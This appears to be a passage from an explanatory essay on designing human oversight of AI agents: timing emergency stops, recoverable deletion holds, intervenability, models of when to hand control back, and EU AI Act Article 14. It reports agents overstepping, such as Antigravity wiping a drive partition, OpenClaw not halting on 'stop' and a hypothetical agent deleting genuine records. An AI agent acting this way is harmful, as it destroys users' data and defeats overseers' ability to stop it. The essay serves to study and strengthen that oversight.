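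The next step is to find the deadline, which can be much later than the agent's action if, for example, deleted files go to a recycle bin. But engineers should test this with the commands the agent uses. When a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. The user could recover little of the data.

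The company then measures how long its supervisors take to respond. It should test the people who will do the job while they are busy with their normal work, without letting them know when a failure is coming or what it will be. Some tests should come late in a long session. The company plans for the 95th percentile response time and separately counts the people who never respond or choose the wrong action.

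The stop needs its own test. Someone should try it from a phone, during a long command and while other agents are working on parts of the task, and measure how long it takes until the last effect. Such a test might have warned Summer Yue that typing "stop" would not stop OpenClaw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary, so the test should include restoring the data.

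If the slow supervisors' response time plus the delay in stopping is longer than the time available, the company can't rely on an override. It has five alternatives:

- Require consent before the action. The supervisor then has no deadline, but may still approve something harmful.
- Delay the action or slow it down, so that less harm happens before someone responds.
- Make the action reversible for long enough that people will notice a mistake.
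- Add automatic protection that doesn't wait for a person, such as a limit on how many files the agent can delete.
- Withhold autonomy, so that the agent only advises and a person carries out the action.

The last option works like the minimum height for using an autopilot, which keeps the automation off where an override would come too late.

### An agent that deletes five records a second

In an example with invented numbers, a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from a database of 20,000 customer records. The agent misreads the task and starts deleting genuine records at five per second. The company could re-enter 100 records by hand, so it sets 100 as the most it is willing to lose. The time available to stop the agent is therefore 100 ÷ 5 = 20 seconds.

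In unannounced tests, the median time from the first wrong deletion until the agent stops is 40 seconds, with a σ of 0.6. The number of records lost is:

Loss = 5 × t

Here t is the time in seconds until the agent stops. The median loss is 5 × 40 = 200 records. The median time and σ are the same as in the earlier pump example, so the 95th percentile time is again 107 seconds, and 88% of supervisors would miss the 20-second deadline. At 107 seconds, the loss is about 540 records.

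Now suppose the database keeps each deleted record in a recoverable form for ten minutes before erasing it, and that the stop button also halts the erasing. The permanent loss becomes:

Loss = 5 × max(0, t − 600)

The time available rises from 20 to 620 seconds, so a supervisor who takes 107 seconds still acts in time. The calculated probability of being late falls below one in 100,000 without the supervisor becoming any faster.

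That tiny probability covers only people who are watching and eventually respond. If the supervisor goes to lunch for half an hour, the agent deletes 9,000 records, and 6,000 of them are gone for good. Other changes help more in that case:

| Change | Median permanent loss | 95th percentile | Loss if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 records | 540 | 20,000 |
| One deletion every two seconds | 20 | 54 | 20,000 |
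| Ten-minute recoverable hold | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Automatic pause after 50 deletions | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both the hold and the pause | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The automatic pause limits the loss even if the supervisor never comes back. But if the database really contains 2,000 duplicates, the agent will pause about 40 times, and the supervisor may soon let it resume each time without looking.

A single check of the whole plan would be better. The agent first lists the 2,000 records it would delete, and an employee checks 60 of them at random. If 5% of the list is wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, but the employee still has to recognize it.

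The company could then write the rule like this: "The agent may delete only records on a list that a named employee has sampled. Every deleted record stays recoverable for ten minutes. If the agent tries to delete anything else, the database blocks the deletion and pauses the agent."

### Intervenability and when to take back control

In a 2026 paper, Herrmann uses "intervenability" to mean people's ability to change a system's behavior temporarily without shutting it down. An emergency stop can require an awkward restart, so people may hesitate to use it. Herrmann wants people to have an option between shutting the system down completely and letting it carry on.

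Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they need. At the lowest level, a driver pauses automatic parking until a group of children has passed. At the highest, someone changes several connected processes and has to anticipate the side effects. More planning probably means a longer response time, so when little time is available, an override rule should depend only on a simple pause. The supervisor can plan any further intervention afterwards.

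The levels come from a theory of how people plan actions, and Herrmann did not measure how long each one takes. He also writes that no empirical studies have yet established what an interface for such interventions needs. Controls should be quick to reach, but the chapter gives no way to calculate whether they are quick enough.

Yan and colleagues ask when a person should take over from an agent and when to hand control back. They assume that one error makes others more likely, for example because the agent builds on its own false claim. For a single type of error, a simple version of their model is:

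λ(t) = μ + Σ α·e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ is the expected rate of errors at time t, and μ is the rate when there have been no recent errors. Each past error, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at a speed set by β. Suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour, and each error raises the rate by three an hour, with the increase halving every 20 minutes. The rate is 4 an hour just after an error, 2.5 after 20 minutes and about 1.4 after an hour.

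Some evidence supports this pattern. In records of coding agents and in a benchmark with 9,017 decisions, models that took past errors into account predicted later errors better than models that did not. But the test set for the coding agents contained only 52 errors, and the paper describes the analysis as exploratory.

They then trained a program to decide when to switch control in a simulated project. The AI started in control, and the researchers varied how strongly one error led to others:

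| Strength of the effect, relative to the baseline | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 46.4% |
| 1.5 | 73.6% |

When the researchers raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline, the human share fell from 76.0% to 13.7%. These results come from a simulated project with assumed costs, so a company can't use the percentages as staffing targets.

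The model also can't show whether an emergency override will arrive in time. It sets the rate at which control tends to switch, "not a guaranteed instantaneous emergency stop". With an average wait of 60 seconds, the person would take over within nine seconds only 14% of the time. The model assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly, and the researchers leave detection delays for future work. The model is more useful for deciding how long to supervise an agent closely after an error. For example, a company might require approval for every change in the following hour, even if the agent seems to have recovered.

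### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

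The article sets no time limit for the person to act or for the system to stop. Perez adds that it doesn't specify who may order a stop or what happens if the stop comes too late. Other rules are no more complete. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to these dates:

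| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

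The delay gives hospitals more time. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) wrote *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, when the deadline was still August 2026. They cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

The postponement came partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, which covers quality management. A standard still in development could specify how to test whether people can stop a system in time.

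Even without one, the word "effectively" may matter. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that someone who approves everything without real judgment is not providing oversight, even though the system can't act without that person. By the same reasoning, a stop button that people can't use in time would not provide effective oversight. A company could use its timing tests as evidence that its supervisors can intervene, though the article doesn't specifically require such tests.

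For actions too fast for a person to correct, such as a car's emergency braking, Baum and Laux suggest that people set limits in advance and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. The limit on deletions in the database example is one such limit.

### When a delay or an approval does harm

The main objection to such a rule is that waiting can do harm and that people soon approve requests automatically. Both happen, so the rule has to weigh the cost of each safeguard against what it prevents. For an approval step, the expected saving per request is:

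Saving = p × c × H

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, c is the probability that the reviewer catches it, and H is the cost of the harm. Suppose one deletion request in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one costs $100,000, and each review costs $10 in staff time and delay. If reviewers catch wrong requests at the refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment, about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests, a review saves an average of $17 at first but only $5 later, which is less than it costs.

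The approval step is therefore worth having only if reviewers see few requests. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If a company required approval only for those, 500 actions would produce about four requests. Irreversible actions can be hard to recognize, as the PocketOS deletion showed, so the service that stores the data is better placed than the agent to enforce the approval.

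A delay doesn't always slow the work. In the database example, the records disappear from view immediately but aren't permanently erased for ten minutes. But a patient in shock can't wait ten minutes for norepinephrine, and a security program may need to block an intruder within seconds.

For urgent cases, the rule must specify what the agent does if nobody responds. If a wrong action would do more harm than a late one, as with a large bank transfer, the agent should wait for approval. If waiting is more dangerous, the agent can act within fixed limits and let a person intervene.

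It also helps if people can stop part of what a system is doing. A supervisor may act sooner if stopping one risky task doesn't mean losing the rest of the day's work. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a range of interventions, from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating and terminating it.

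Some actions may be too urgent to wait for approval, impossible to reverse and too dangerous to get wrong. If engineers can't build reliable automatic protection for such an action, the company should apply Bainbridge's rule for the fastest industrial failures and not let the agent take it.
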